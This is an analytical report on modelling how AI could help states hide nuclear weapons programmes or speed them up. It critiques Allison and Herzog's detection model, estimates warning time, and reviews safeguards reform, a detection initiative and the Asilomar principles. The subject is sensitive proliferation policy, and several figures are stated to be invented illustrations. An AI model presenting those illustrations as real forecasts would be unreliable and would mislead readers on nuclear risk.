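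λ(t) = 0.05 × [1 + 3 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × (RAI − 40)))]

The rate stays near 0.05 until hiding has a large advantage, then climbs towards 0.20, four times the original.

The other assumption is a "moonshot" investment in detection, such as AI-enhanced monitoring or heat-sensing satellites. The investment adds 12 points in year 1 and 10 in each of years 3 and 6, and makes detection respond more sharply to the gap.

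| Case | Crossing, in years | R(10) | R(10) with temptation | Crossing with heavy investment | R(10) with investment | R(10) with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 10.3 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive AI | 4.4 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 7.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 1.1 | 0.40 | 1.44 | 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

An R(10) of 1.44 means a 76% chance of at least one undetected attempt. Heavy investment nearly eliminates the risk in the slow case and halves it in the middle one. In the fastest case it delays the crossing by only four months, so it barely changes R(10) unless the model includes temptation. Investment then has more effect because it holds the final gap at 38 points, just below the level where the rate of attempts rises fastest.

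In the slow case, the investment nearly eliminates undetected attempts only if the count stops at ten years. Allison and Herzog write that detectors stay ahead for the decade and put the crossing at infinity, but P overtakes the upgraded D about four months after the decade ends. Over 15 years, with no more upgrades on either path, the same investment would cut the expected number of undetected attempts by a little under half, compared with 98% over ten years.

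### The assumption behind the largest figure

Without temptation, R(10) can't exceed 0.05 × 0.9 × 10, or 0.45, however fast AI improves. The fastest case reaches 0.40, so an AI system that, from the first day, made secret programmes as hard to detect as the model allows would add only 0.05.

The rise from 0.40 to 1.44 therefore comes entirely from the assumed multiplier on the rate of attempts. Allison and Herzog chose it to represent two or three previously deterred states starting secret programmes, and say that such settings rest on "plausibility rather than precedent". Even a full fourfold rate for ten years would add only 1.5 attempts, so the multiplier is not extreme by their standard.

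The assumption that easier hiding would tempt states to start building weapons is hard to justify from history. A state that held back for lack of a motive, as Sweden apparently did, would have no reason to start just because hiding became easier. Easier hiding would be more tempting to a state that wants a weapon but fears being caught, or to one that suspects a rival of secretly building a weapon. Nobody knows how many latent states are in either position.

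### How often states start secret programmes

R(10) is also proportional to the basic rate of 0.05 attempts a year. Allison and Herzog support this rate partly by assuming that each of about ten advanced states has a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme in any year, but the 0.5% is a guess. They also say the rate reproduces the IAEA's 90% detection probability, which is puzzling, because how often states try doesn't determine what share of attempts are detected.

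Their historical argument is more useful. They count four secret efforts uncovered between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, or about 0.12 a year. Leaving out Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes began before 1991, halves the rate to 0.06.

Applied consistently, that rule would also exclude Iran, whose programme began in 1985 according to Hymans's list. Only Syria would remain, giving a rate of 0.03. The count also omits Libya. According to Montgomery, American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that A.Q. Khan was shipping nuclear technology there, three years before a ship carrying parts was intercepted. Libya's programme began in 1970, so it belongs in the longer count but not the shorter one.

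A list of discovered programmes also omits any that went undetected. The true rate of attempts would be about 11% higher than the rate of discoveries if detectors caught 90% of attempts, and double if they caught half.

Even if the count of two is right, two events in 34 years are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 0.007 to 0.21 a year. That range alone would put the fastest case without temptation anywhere from 0.06 to 1.7, a wider spread than the difference between the three AI cases. The ranking of the cases doesn't change, because the same rate applies to all of them.

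### How good detection is today

The model may overstate how well today's detectors work. Allison and Herzog set the steepness of the detection curve to match the IAEA's goal of detecting about 90% of significant diversions of nuclear material. But their formula gives a detection probability above 99.99% at the starting index of −30, and the probability falls to 90% only when the index has risen to about −5.

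The IAEA goal is also a doubtful guide to secret programmes. A diversion takes material out of a civil programme, often at sites that inspectors already visit, whereas inspectors have to find a hidden enrichment plant first. Allison and Herzog use the diversion goal to infer a 10% chance of missing undeclared enrichment, without evidence that diversion and undeclared enrichment are equally easy to detect.

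Historical evidence suggests that detection is more likely to succeed than concealment, but not that it is nearly certain. Research described on the website Good Authority compared American, British and German intelligence during the Cold War and found that Western agencies had a remarkably good record of tracking the spread of nuclear weapons technology, with American intelligence performing best. Intentions were harder to judge, since even a country's own leaders may not know whether they want a weapon or how soon. The inspectors' failure in Iraq is another reason to doubt that the probability of detection is close to 100%.

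If detection stayed at 90% for the whole decade, R(10) would be 0.05. This is a better baseline for judging AI's effect than the model's starting point, which implies almost no undetected attempts. Compared with this baseline, the slow case roughly triples the risk.

### A crossing that nobody could observe

In the fastest case, the crossing comes 1.07 years after the 2025 baseline, which is October 2026 if counted from the paper's publication in late September 2025. With a doubling time of four months, close to METR's recent estimates for software, it would have come after 0.6 years, in about May 2026.

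The indices have no units, so no test, inspection or intelligence report could show whether P had risen from 20 to 50. Two people could agree about every recent advance in AI and still disagree about whether P was 30 or 80. METR's time horizon also has faults, but two people can run the same tasks and compare their results.

Allison and Herzog anticipate this criticism. They call the index a heuristic for structuring analysis of the race and clarifying its stakes, not a predictive tool. Their online version of the model, in *The Technological Arms Race for Nuclear (In)visibility* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), includes a note that it is a conceptual framework and not a forecast.

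This is a fair defence of the crossing dates, which the paper never presents as predictions. It is a weaker defence of the conclusion that investment in detection stops being worthwhile once g passes about 1, because that conclusion depends on the numbers chosen. Even with heavy investment, D never rises above 82, while P can reach 120. Enabling technology therefore always overtakes detection eventually, and faster AI makes this happen sooner. If the ceiling on P were 80, the upgraded detectors would be ahead again from year 6 even in the fastest case. The paper tests ceilings from 100 to 140, all above 82.

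The fastest case also applies AI's growth rate to all of P, although P includes manufacturing and other technologies. Suppose half of P grows at the AI rate and half at the slow rate. If the halves add together, the crossing moves from 1.1 years to 1.7 years. If concealment requires both, so that the slower half sets the limit, the crossing comes at 6.3 years, as in the slow case. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because, as Montgomery points out, a building full of 3D-printed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, gives off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges.

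### Errors in the published paper

Several statements in the paper conflict with its own equations.

The most visible error is a reversed sign in equation 2, the first version of the detection formula. It makes detection more likely as the proliferator pulls ahead. Equation 5, the version given above, has the correct sign. The reported results fit equation 5, since equation 2 would give about 0.3 in the slow case instead of 0.17. The reversed sign looks like a printing error, although the appendix repeats it.

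A more serious problem concerns the detection floor, the 10% chance of discovery that remains however good concealment becomes. Allison and Herzog write that raising the floor to 15% would halve R(10) in the fastest cases. But in equation 5, that change lowers the maximum chance of escape from 90% to 85%, which cuts R(10) by about 6%. This is consistent with the appendix, where lowering the floor from 25% to 5%, a change four times as large, raises R(10) by only about a quarter.

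The paper also says that raising the temptation setting from 1 to 5 (the formula above uses 3) more than doubles R(10) in all three AI cases. This is true of the fastest case but can't be true of the slow one, where the paper's own results show that temptation has almost no effect.

The values in a table of "elasticities" are each scenario's percentage difference from the middle case, although the table is meant to show how strongly risk responds to a one-point change in the index. The entry for the fastest case with temptation is 4.516 because that case's 1.44 is about 450% higher than the middle case's 0.26. The entry doesn't measure the effect of a small improvement in detection.

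The published settings don't quite reproduce the results with temptation either. Integrating the equations gives about 1.34 in the fastest case and 0.42 in the middle one, while the paper reports 1.44 and 0.36. If the rate of attempts responds about twice as steeply to the index, the results come close to both reported figures, so the simulation may have used a different setting from the published one.

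None of these errors changes the order of the three cases. The error about the floor matters most, because it makes a small improvement in detection look far more valuable than it is in the model.

### Programme length and the response to a crisis

The model does not account for how long a programme lasts. Each attempt has one chance of being detected, fixed when the attempt begins, although a real programme could be discovered in any year. If the 10% floor were a yearly chance, a seven-year programme would have a 48% chance of never being detected, and the maximum R(10) without temptation would fall from 0.45 to 0.24. In that case, raising the floor to 15% would cut the risk by a third, which is closer to the paper's claim.

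Allison and Herzog describe an R(10) of 0.40 as 0.4 successful covert attempts per decade, but they count an attempt as successful if it avoids detection, even if it never produces a weapon. Many past programmes ended without one. The model can't show whether AI would help more programmes produce a weapon, how long a programme would take or how much warning outsiders would have.

Montgomery would also object that the model omits how each side responds to the other's advances. He expects these responses to leave emerging technologies with little net effect on proliferation, which he calls "quasi-homeostasis", a term borrowed from the political scientist Robert Jervis. For example, governments strengthened export controls after they discovered Iraq's programme and again after they exposed the Khan network.

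Allison and Herzog likewise say that detection has improved in response to crises, but their model fixes the upgrade dates in advance. If each crossing instead alarmed governments enough to produce one extra ten-point upgrade a year later, detectors in the slow case would regain the lead and hold it for about another year. In the fastest case, P would still be 24 points ahead after the upgrade. Montgomery's argument therefore depends on institutions responding about as quickly as the technology improves, and his examples come from decades when the technology improved much more slowly.

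AI could also help detection improve faster, but the model's standard detection path does not include this effect because it is based on past improvements such as environmental sampling and satellite imagery. Montgomery thinks AI and remote sensing seem at first to favour detectors, although results so far have been mixed. In one pilot study, software that searched news articles for signs of proliferation missed known risks. A state can also learn from better satellites what outsiders are able to see, and therefore what to hide.

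### Reception and rival models

A search found no published reply to the model. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where Herzog works, the Society for Risk Analysis and the editors of its journal, *Risk Analysis*, gave the paper an award as one of the year's most significant for the theory or practice of risk analysis (*CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award*, 2025). The award is evidence that specialists valued the approach, but it doesn't make up for the lack of a published attempt to reproduce the results.

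Other researchers have modelled proliferation differently. In *A Quantitative Risk Assessment for the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, Crevar objects to methods that try to predict when a country will build a weapon, and proposes assessing each country's potential over time. A student research laboratory at William & Mary, an American university, is developing a risk score for each state. Both approaches focus on which states might try to build a weapon, a question that Allison and Herzog reduce to a single rate. The National Research Council's *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013) found that officials most often rely on teams of experts who study one case at a time.

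Allison and Herzog suggest combining their model with one that represents states as separate actors who respond to each other. *Addressing Intelligence Adaptive Nuclear Nonproliferation Analysis* (Elmore, 2014) describes an older model of this general kind, a simulation called BANE developed at Texas A&M University. It gives each state or organisation that spreads or prevents nuclear weapons its own characteristics. Such a model could let one country's secret programme prompt a rival to start another, a possibility Allison and Herzog rule out by assuming that attempts are independent. BANE predates large language models, so researchers would first have to decide which actors AI helps and by how much.

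## Combining the evidence, and what it means for warning time

A forecaster can combine this evidence into a date by adding three periods: the years until a model has the necessary ability, the years from then until a particular state can use that model, and the length of the state's programme after any speed-up. The table does this for a state that has little nuclear capability and starts its programme only once it has AI help. The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

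| Term | Low (years) | Central (years) | High (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the capability exists | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Until the state has access | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| Programme length with AI | 4.6 | 7.3 | 10 |
| Total | about 5 | about 9 | 17 |

A capability term of zero means that some model can already do the work. The public can't rule this out because the most relevant test results are secret. If METR's software trend carried over fully to nuclear work, one year would be enough for models to reach tasks that take an expert about ten weeks. A term of five years allows for nuclear ability to lag well behind software ability. The access values range from a short open-weight lag to the two years a state might spend assembling computers, data and staff. The programme lengths come from applying the speed-up formula to a programme that would take ten years without AI.

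Programme length accounts for 5.4 of the 12 years between the low and high totals, capability for 5 and access for 1.75. The example probably understates the range for programme length, because it assumes a baseline of ten years, while past programmes lasted from three to 33. If the baseline is instead 17 years, the average for later successful programmes, the same assumptions about AI give a programme length of 7.8 to 17 years.

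### Why the extremes overstate the range

The low total of five years requires all three terms to be low. If each has a one-in-ten chance of being at or below its low value, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are is one in a thousand. Five years is therefore far more extreme than any of the values that went into it. A common approximation is to square each term's distance from its central value, add the squares and take the square root. This gives √(1² + 0.75² + 2.7²), or 3.0 years, on the low side and √(4² + 1² + 2.7²), or 4.9 years, on the high side, which narrows the range from 5–17 years to about 6–14.

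The errors probably aren't independent. If AI progress stays fast, the capability will arrive early, and the better models that follow should also shorten the programme more, which makes extreme outcomes more likely than under the approximation. Some errors could offset each other, though. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies recounts. An equally alarming nuclear ability might arrive early but then stay restricted for longer.

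### A state that does not wait

The sum is for a state that waits for AI before starting, which a determined government has no reason to do. If the state starts a ten-year programme today and gets the AI system after two years, eight years of work remain. The central speed-up cuts that to 5.8 years, so the state finishes after 7.8 years, a year and a half sooner than if it had waited. In the high case, starting now takes ten years and waiting takes 17, so the 17-year figure applies only to a state whose decision to start depends on AI.

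Once a state has started a weapons programme, the date it gets AI has little effect on when it finishes. If knowledge work is spread evenly through the programme, getting the AI system a year later delays the weapon by about three months, while adding a year to the time the programme would have taken without AI delays it by about nine. Forecasters estimating the finish date should therefore spend more effort on the state's industry and institutions than on the next AI model.

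None of these totals includes the chance that a state starts a programme at all, or that the programme fails.

### Latent states and non-state groups

For a latent state, the programme term is much shorter and depends mostly on whether the state already has fissile material. The access term is also short, since the state can run an open-weight model on its own computers. The capability term could be longer than for a beginner, because a latent state most needs help with weaponisation, where models have the least data to learn from. A latent state that moved quickly might therefore finish a weapon before any AI system could give it that help. The largest unknown is whether the state's leaders will decide to build one.

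The IAEA already makes estimates of this kind. According to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), analysts work out the paths by which a state could acquire material for a weapon and how long each would take, given the state's industry, equipment and knowledge. They class the paths as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more), and inspectors check the shorter paths more often and more intensively. If AI shortened every path by 27%, as in the central case, paths of 5 to 6.8 years would become medium term and paths of 2 to 2.7 years would become near term. The IAEA could probably make that adjustment without new legal powers, because it already reassesses states' technical capabilities periodically. However, its paths concern material, so they would not capture faster weaponisation.

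The sum does not work for a non-state group because such a group can't build a production plant, which leaves the third term undefined. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, consider it possible that a group could make a crude device from information that is already public, which leaves access to material as the main bottleneck. If so, better answers about design would change little, and a yearly probability of theft of material is more useful than a date. AI could raise that probability by helping with planning, although some of the experts Lackner and Kara consulted doubted that the newest models add much, since older software could also sift large amounts of data.

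### Which uncertainties could shrink

Allison and Herzog distinguish randomness inherent in a system, such as whether a particular intelligence operation succeeds, from uncertainty about how the system works. They think AI mainly increases the second kind. Someone deciding how to act on a forecast also needs to consider who could supply the missing knowledge.

More testing would help with several unknowns, including how models compare with engineers on civilian nuclear tasks, how much expert teams gain from AI, and how far open-weight models trail on specialised work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* calls for better evaluations, benchmarks that measure what they are supposed to, and indicators of changes in AI's trajectory, including the automation of AI research. This work would reduce the uncertainty in the capability and access terms. It would help most in predicting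 what a waiting state will do, since a state that has already started depends less on when AI arrives.

Secrecy keeps other answers from the public. The US government has its own test results, and its weapons laboratories could estimate how much of a design project is knowledge work. Intelligence agencies may know whether any state is using AI in a secret programme. A classified estimate could therefore be much narrower than any public one, and its central value could differ without outsiders being able to tell.

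The rest depends on whether leaders decide to build a weapon, whether companies release the parameters of their best models, and whether governments let inspectors in. Nobody has made these political choices yet, and better tests can't settle them. For latent states, they matter more than everything else in the estimate, while for a state starting from little, the biggest uncertainty is what would delay its programme.

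### How much warning AI could remove

How much warning time is lost depends on whether AI saves time before or after outsiders notice the programme. Suppose they would notice a ten-year programme at the end of its fourth year, which gives them six years' warning, and AI shortens the programme to 7.3 years. Outsiders still have six years' warning if all the time is saved before they notice, but only 3.3 years if it is all saved afterwards.

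A state starting from little does much of its learning and planning early, before outsiders can detect anything, so AI may help it finish sooner without shortening the warning much. A latent state under regular inspection is more worrying, because its first visible step might be diverting material or expelling inspectors. Weaponisation would come after that, so any time AI saved on it would shorten the warning by the same amount.

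AI may also help outsiders detect a nuclear weapons programme earlier. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, say that commercial innovation could improve confidence in warnings but also raise the risk of proliferation. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, suggest that machine learning could help analysts notice changes at sensitive sites in satellite images and interpret noisy purchasing records. Inspectors could also use a digital model of a plant to prepare for a visit.

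Politics can remove warning time even without AI. Israeli and American attacks in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but much of the enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons-grade, probably survived. In February 2026 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the normal implementation of safeguards was "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). That June, the agency's board ordered Iran to declare the material and let inspectors verify it (Dawn, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*, 2026). Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. When a state may already hold uranium close to weapons-grade and nobody can check, the first sign of a weapons effort could come very late.

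### How fast inspections can change

Inspection rules change much more slowly than AI models do. The best-documented reform followed the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, and Mayhew (2023) traces it step by step in *Proactive or Reactive*.

In April 1991 the UN Security Council asked the IAEA to verify that Iraq had dismantled its programme. The agency's staff first proposed stronger inspections that October, and its board approved the proposals in February 1992. One of them reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections. Finding sites that a state had not declared was harder, and in December 1993 the agency started a two-year programme to develop measures for doing so. By June 1995 the staff had divided the measures into those the agency could use at once and those for which it wanted new legal authority. A committee negotiated the second group, and the board approved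 the result, the Model Additional Protocol, on 15 May 1997. States that accept it give inspectors more information and access to more places.

| Reform | Period | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Special inspections reaffirmed, earlier information on plant designs | April 1991 to February 1992 | 10 months |
| Model Additional Protocol | April 1991 to May 1997 | 6 years |
| Integrated safeguards, combining the old and new measures | 1997 to 2002 | about 5 years |
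| Standard method for analysing each state's paths to material | 2019 to 2024 | about 5 years |

The need for new legal authority explains only part of the delay. The last two reforms took about five years each, even though the first changed the concept more than the law and the second was an internal procedure. By June 2025 the agency had applied the new procedure to 45 states.

Adoption takes longer still, because the protocol is voluntary. In June 2025, 28 years after the board approved the text, the IAEA counted 144 states with a protocol in force and 47 with a safeguards agreement but no protocol. Of the 144, 138 also had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's nuclear material. A year later the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) counted 140 such states. At two a year, the remaining states would need more than two decades. Some may never join. According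 to the website Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil opposes making the protocol a standard for inspections because it regards voluntary measures as separate from legal obligations. States have also been slow to adopt a smaller reform. In 2005 the board tightened the rules for states with very little nuclear material, but 13 were still on the old text in 2025, and the agency can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion about them.

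OpenAI went from o1 to GPT-6.2 in 23 months, slightly less than the time the IAEA gave its staff in 1993 just to develop proposals. Over the six years from the Iraq resolution to the protocol, a time horizon that doubled every seven months would grow about 1,400-fold. That is too long to rely on a trend, but even a tenth of that growth would leave rules written at the start badly out of date.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that such comparisons exaggerate the problem. It thinks the speed of AI progress matters less for agreements than how fast military organisations can absorb AI, which takes years rather than months. The argument is about nuclear-armed militaries, but it resembles Montgomery's point about states that acquired nuclear technology and could not use it. The example above partly supports the argument. In the central case, a state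 starting from little takes about nine years to build a weapon, so a six-year reform that began now would be finished first, though many states might not have adopted it. In the low case, the state has a weapon before the reform is finished, as a latent state probably would if it decided to build one soon.

Mayhew also describes the reforms of 1991 to 1997 as reactive. Governments had discussed strengthening inspections in 1990, before the discovery in Iraq, but they agreed only after that shock. If this pattern repeats, the rules will not change until AI has already helped somebody. The main treaty forum is unlikely to act sooner. The 2026 review conference of the non-proliferation treaty ended without an agreed document, after negotiators had removed all mention of AI from the draft, and these conferences usually take place every five years.

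### The detection initiative

Allison and Herzog propose a Frontier Detection Acceleration Initiative that would bring together governments and their intelligence systems, the IAEA, the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, and technology companies. It would offer prizes and grants for AI inspection tools, build prototype sensors, and put promising technology into use without the usual delays. Teams would regularly look for new routes to a weapon and report them to the people who upgrade detection. Volunteer states could try new tools first, so the initiative would not have to wait for every government to agree.

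The case for the initiative depends on a forecast that AI will make programmes easier to hide, but only at a slow or moderate pace. In the fastest case Allison and Herzog model, heavy investment in detection barely helps, so they prefer export controls, limits on the release of AI model parameters, and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting a weapon.

The proposal also depends on how quickly the detection upgrades arrive. If all three upgrades in the model came two years late, the expected number of undetected attempts in the middle case would rise from 0.13 to about 0.18, losing roughly a third of the benefit. A two-year delay is plausible given the IAEA's record, and Allison and Herzog themselves note that promising tools can go unused for years because of concerns about sovereignty, commercial secrecy and validation. Better sensors also help least with detecting weaponisation, which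 can take place in small laboratories, and tools that need access to a site are useless where the government keeps inspectors out.

Even so, some of the work would be worth doing under almost any forecast. For example, a tool that finds undeclared nuclear plants more reliably is useful whether AI helps proliferators in two years, in ten years or never.

### The Asilomar Principles

In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 experts from universities, governments, weapons laboratories and AI companies to Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The organisers then published seven principles. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets them out in full. Under these principles, AI must protect human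 survival and must not launch nuclear weapons. Its governance must strengthen non-proliferation and include the whole world, and developers must help anticipate risks. Monitoring with AI must be responsible, and AI must not enable disinformation or attacks on nuclear and biological sites.

The fourth principle is the most relevant to forecasting. Under it, developers should assess new capabilities before release, recognise how these might lower the barriers to a weapon, and support stronger oversight as the risk grows. This assumes that developers can foresee a dangerous nuclear capability. Their published tests give little reason for confidence that they can, since most of the large companies have no separate threshold for nuclear weapons.

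The organisers also rely on a judgement about who will benefit. Shaw, Herzog and Potter think the debate pays too much attention to a "bomb in a cave", meaning a terrorist group or weak state that uses AI to overcome material and organisational barriers. They consider technically advanced states more important, citing Allison and Herzog's paper. Herzog co-wrote that paper, the principles and the article, so the three don't independently support one another.

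Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that the United States, China and others are investing so much in AI because it could amplify a state's power. A state that believes this will be reluctant to limit its own models, especially since rivals can easily pass off military uses of AI as civilian ones. This objection is strong against limits on what models may do, but weaker against testing before release, which does not by itself restrict anyone.

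The principles also have practical weaknesses. The organisers, rather than governments or companies, adopted them, and they contain no deadlines or thresholds. Shaw, Herzog and Potter concede that many AI companies do not yet see nuclear restraint as their responsibility, and that a process shaped mainly by Western states and rich companies would lack legitimacy. A second conference, planned for April 2027, is meant to involve a wider group.

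The principles could also slow down the detection initiative, which is meant to save time, because their requirements take time to meet. Under the principles, AI used for monitoring must not weaken standards for explaining a judgement or tracing the data behind it, and developers must protect such tools from proliferators who could use them to learn how to hide. Both requirements are sensible, because a false accusation could start a crisis.

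### Regular contact between AI developers and nuclear experts

Lackner and Kara make a more modest proposal. They want AI developers and nuclear security specialists to meet regularly and informally, under rules that let people speak without attribution. Few people understand both fields, and the meetings could train more. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation and the Frontier Model Forum already held two online meetings in 2025 and a third meeting in Vienna that December. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes the company's continuing work with the NNSA. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies would go further and set up a standing forum in which developers and outside experts decide together which new capabilities need scrutiny or limits.

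Contact of this kind is useful if the leading American companies reach a dangerous capability some months before everyone else, because those months are the time available to act on a warning. If an open-weight developer reached it first, or their lead disappeared, meeting with those companies would provide no head start. Lackner and Kara accept that users can easily disable the safeguards on open-weight models and that some developers may not build any. They conclude that most of the burden will fall on the people who protect nuclear sites. Their meetings dealt with theft and sabotage, so a forum on state programmes would need different participants, some with security clearances.

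Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, dismisses Anthropic's nuclear safeguards as "security theater". The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so a filter is pointless if the model never had access to nuclear secrets. This objection relies on a forecast that models will not work out secret information from public science, which has been harder to defend since AI began proving major theorems. NNSA staff are best placed to check that forecast, so even someone who suspects Khlaaf is right has a reason to support continued contact with them.

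### Signs that should move an estimate

Evidence should raise a forecaster's estimate only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that some model can already help materially with weaponisation, and a company then adds a separate nuclear threshold to its safety policy. If companies would do this 60% of the time when such a model exists and 20% of the time when it doesn't, the policy change is three times as likely if the model exists, and the estimate should rise to 25%. These figures are invented, but using this method requires estimating how often companies would add the threshold even without such a model.

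| Observable sign | What it should change | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| A developer or government restricts a model because of nuclear risk | Earlier capability date | It may be a cheap precaution |
| Models match experienced engineers on long, public, civilian nuclear tasks | Earlier capability date, mainly for producing material | It says little about weaponisation |
| An open-weight model reaches the same level | Earlier access date for almost every state | The state still needs people who can use it |
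| A weapons laboratory publishes data showing that AI shortened a full warhead programme | Shorter programmes, mostly for nuclear-armed states | Laboratories publicise their successes |
| A controlled trial finds that expert teams gain little from AI | Longer programmes | The models may be out of date by publication |
| A state ends or restricts inspections | Less warning time | The motive may be a political dispute |
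| Leaders of a latent state openly question an ally's protection or their treaty commitments | Higher chance of a decision to build | Most such debates have not led to a weapon |
| More states bring the Additional Protocol into force | More warning time in those states | States with something to hide are the least likely to join |

Forecasters should also watch for slower growth in time horizons or a widening gap between open and closed models, since either would push the dates later. They should interpret reports of misuse with particular care, because a first nuclear case could reflect better monitoring by a company rather than a new AI ability.

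Silence should move an estimate less than an announcement does. In the example, the estimate falls from 10% to about 5% if a company adds no threshold. But if secrecy makes silence about equally likely either way, the estimate should stay close to 10%.
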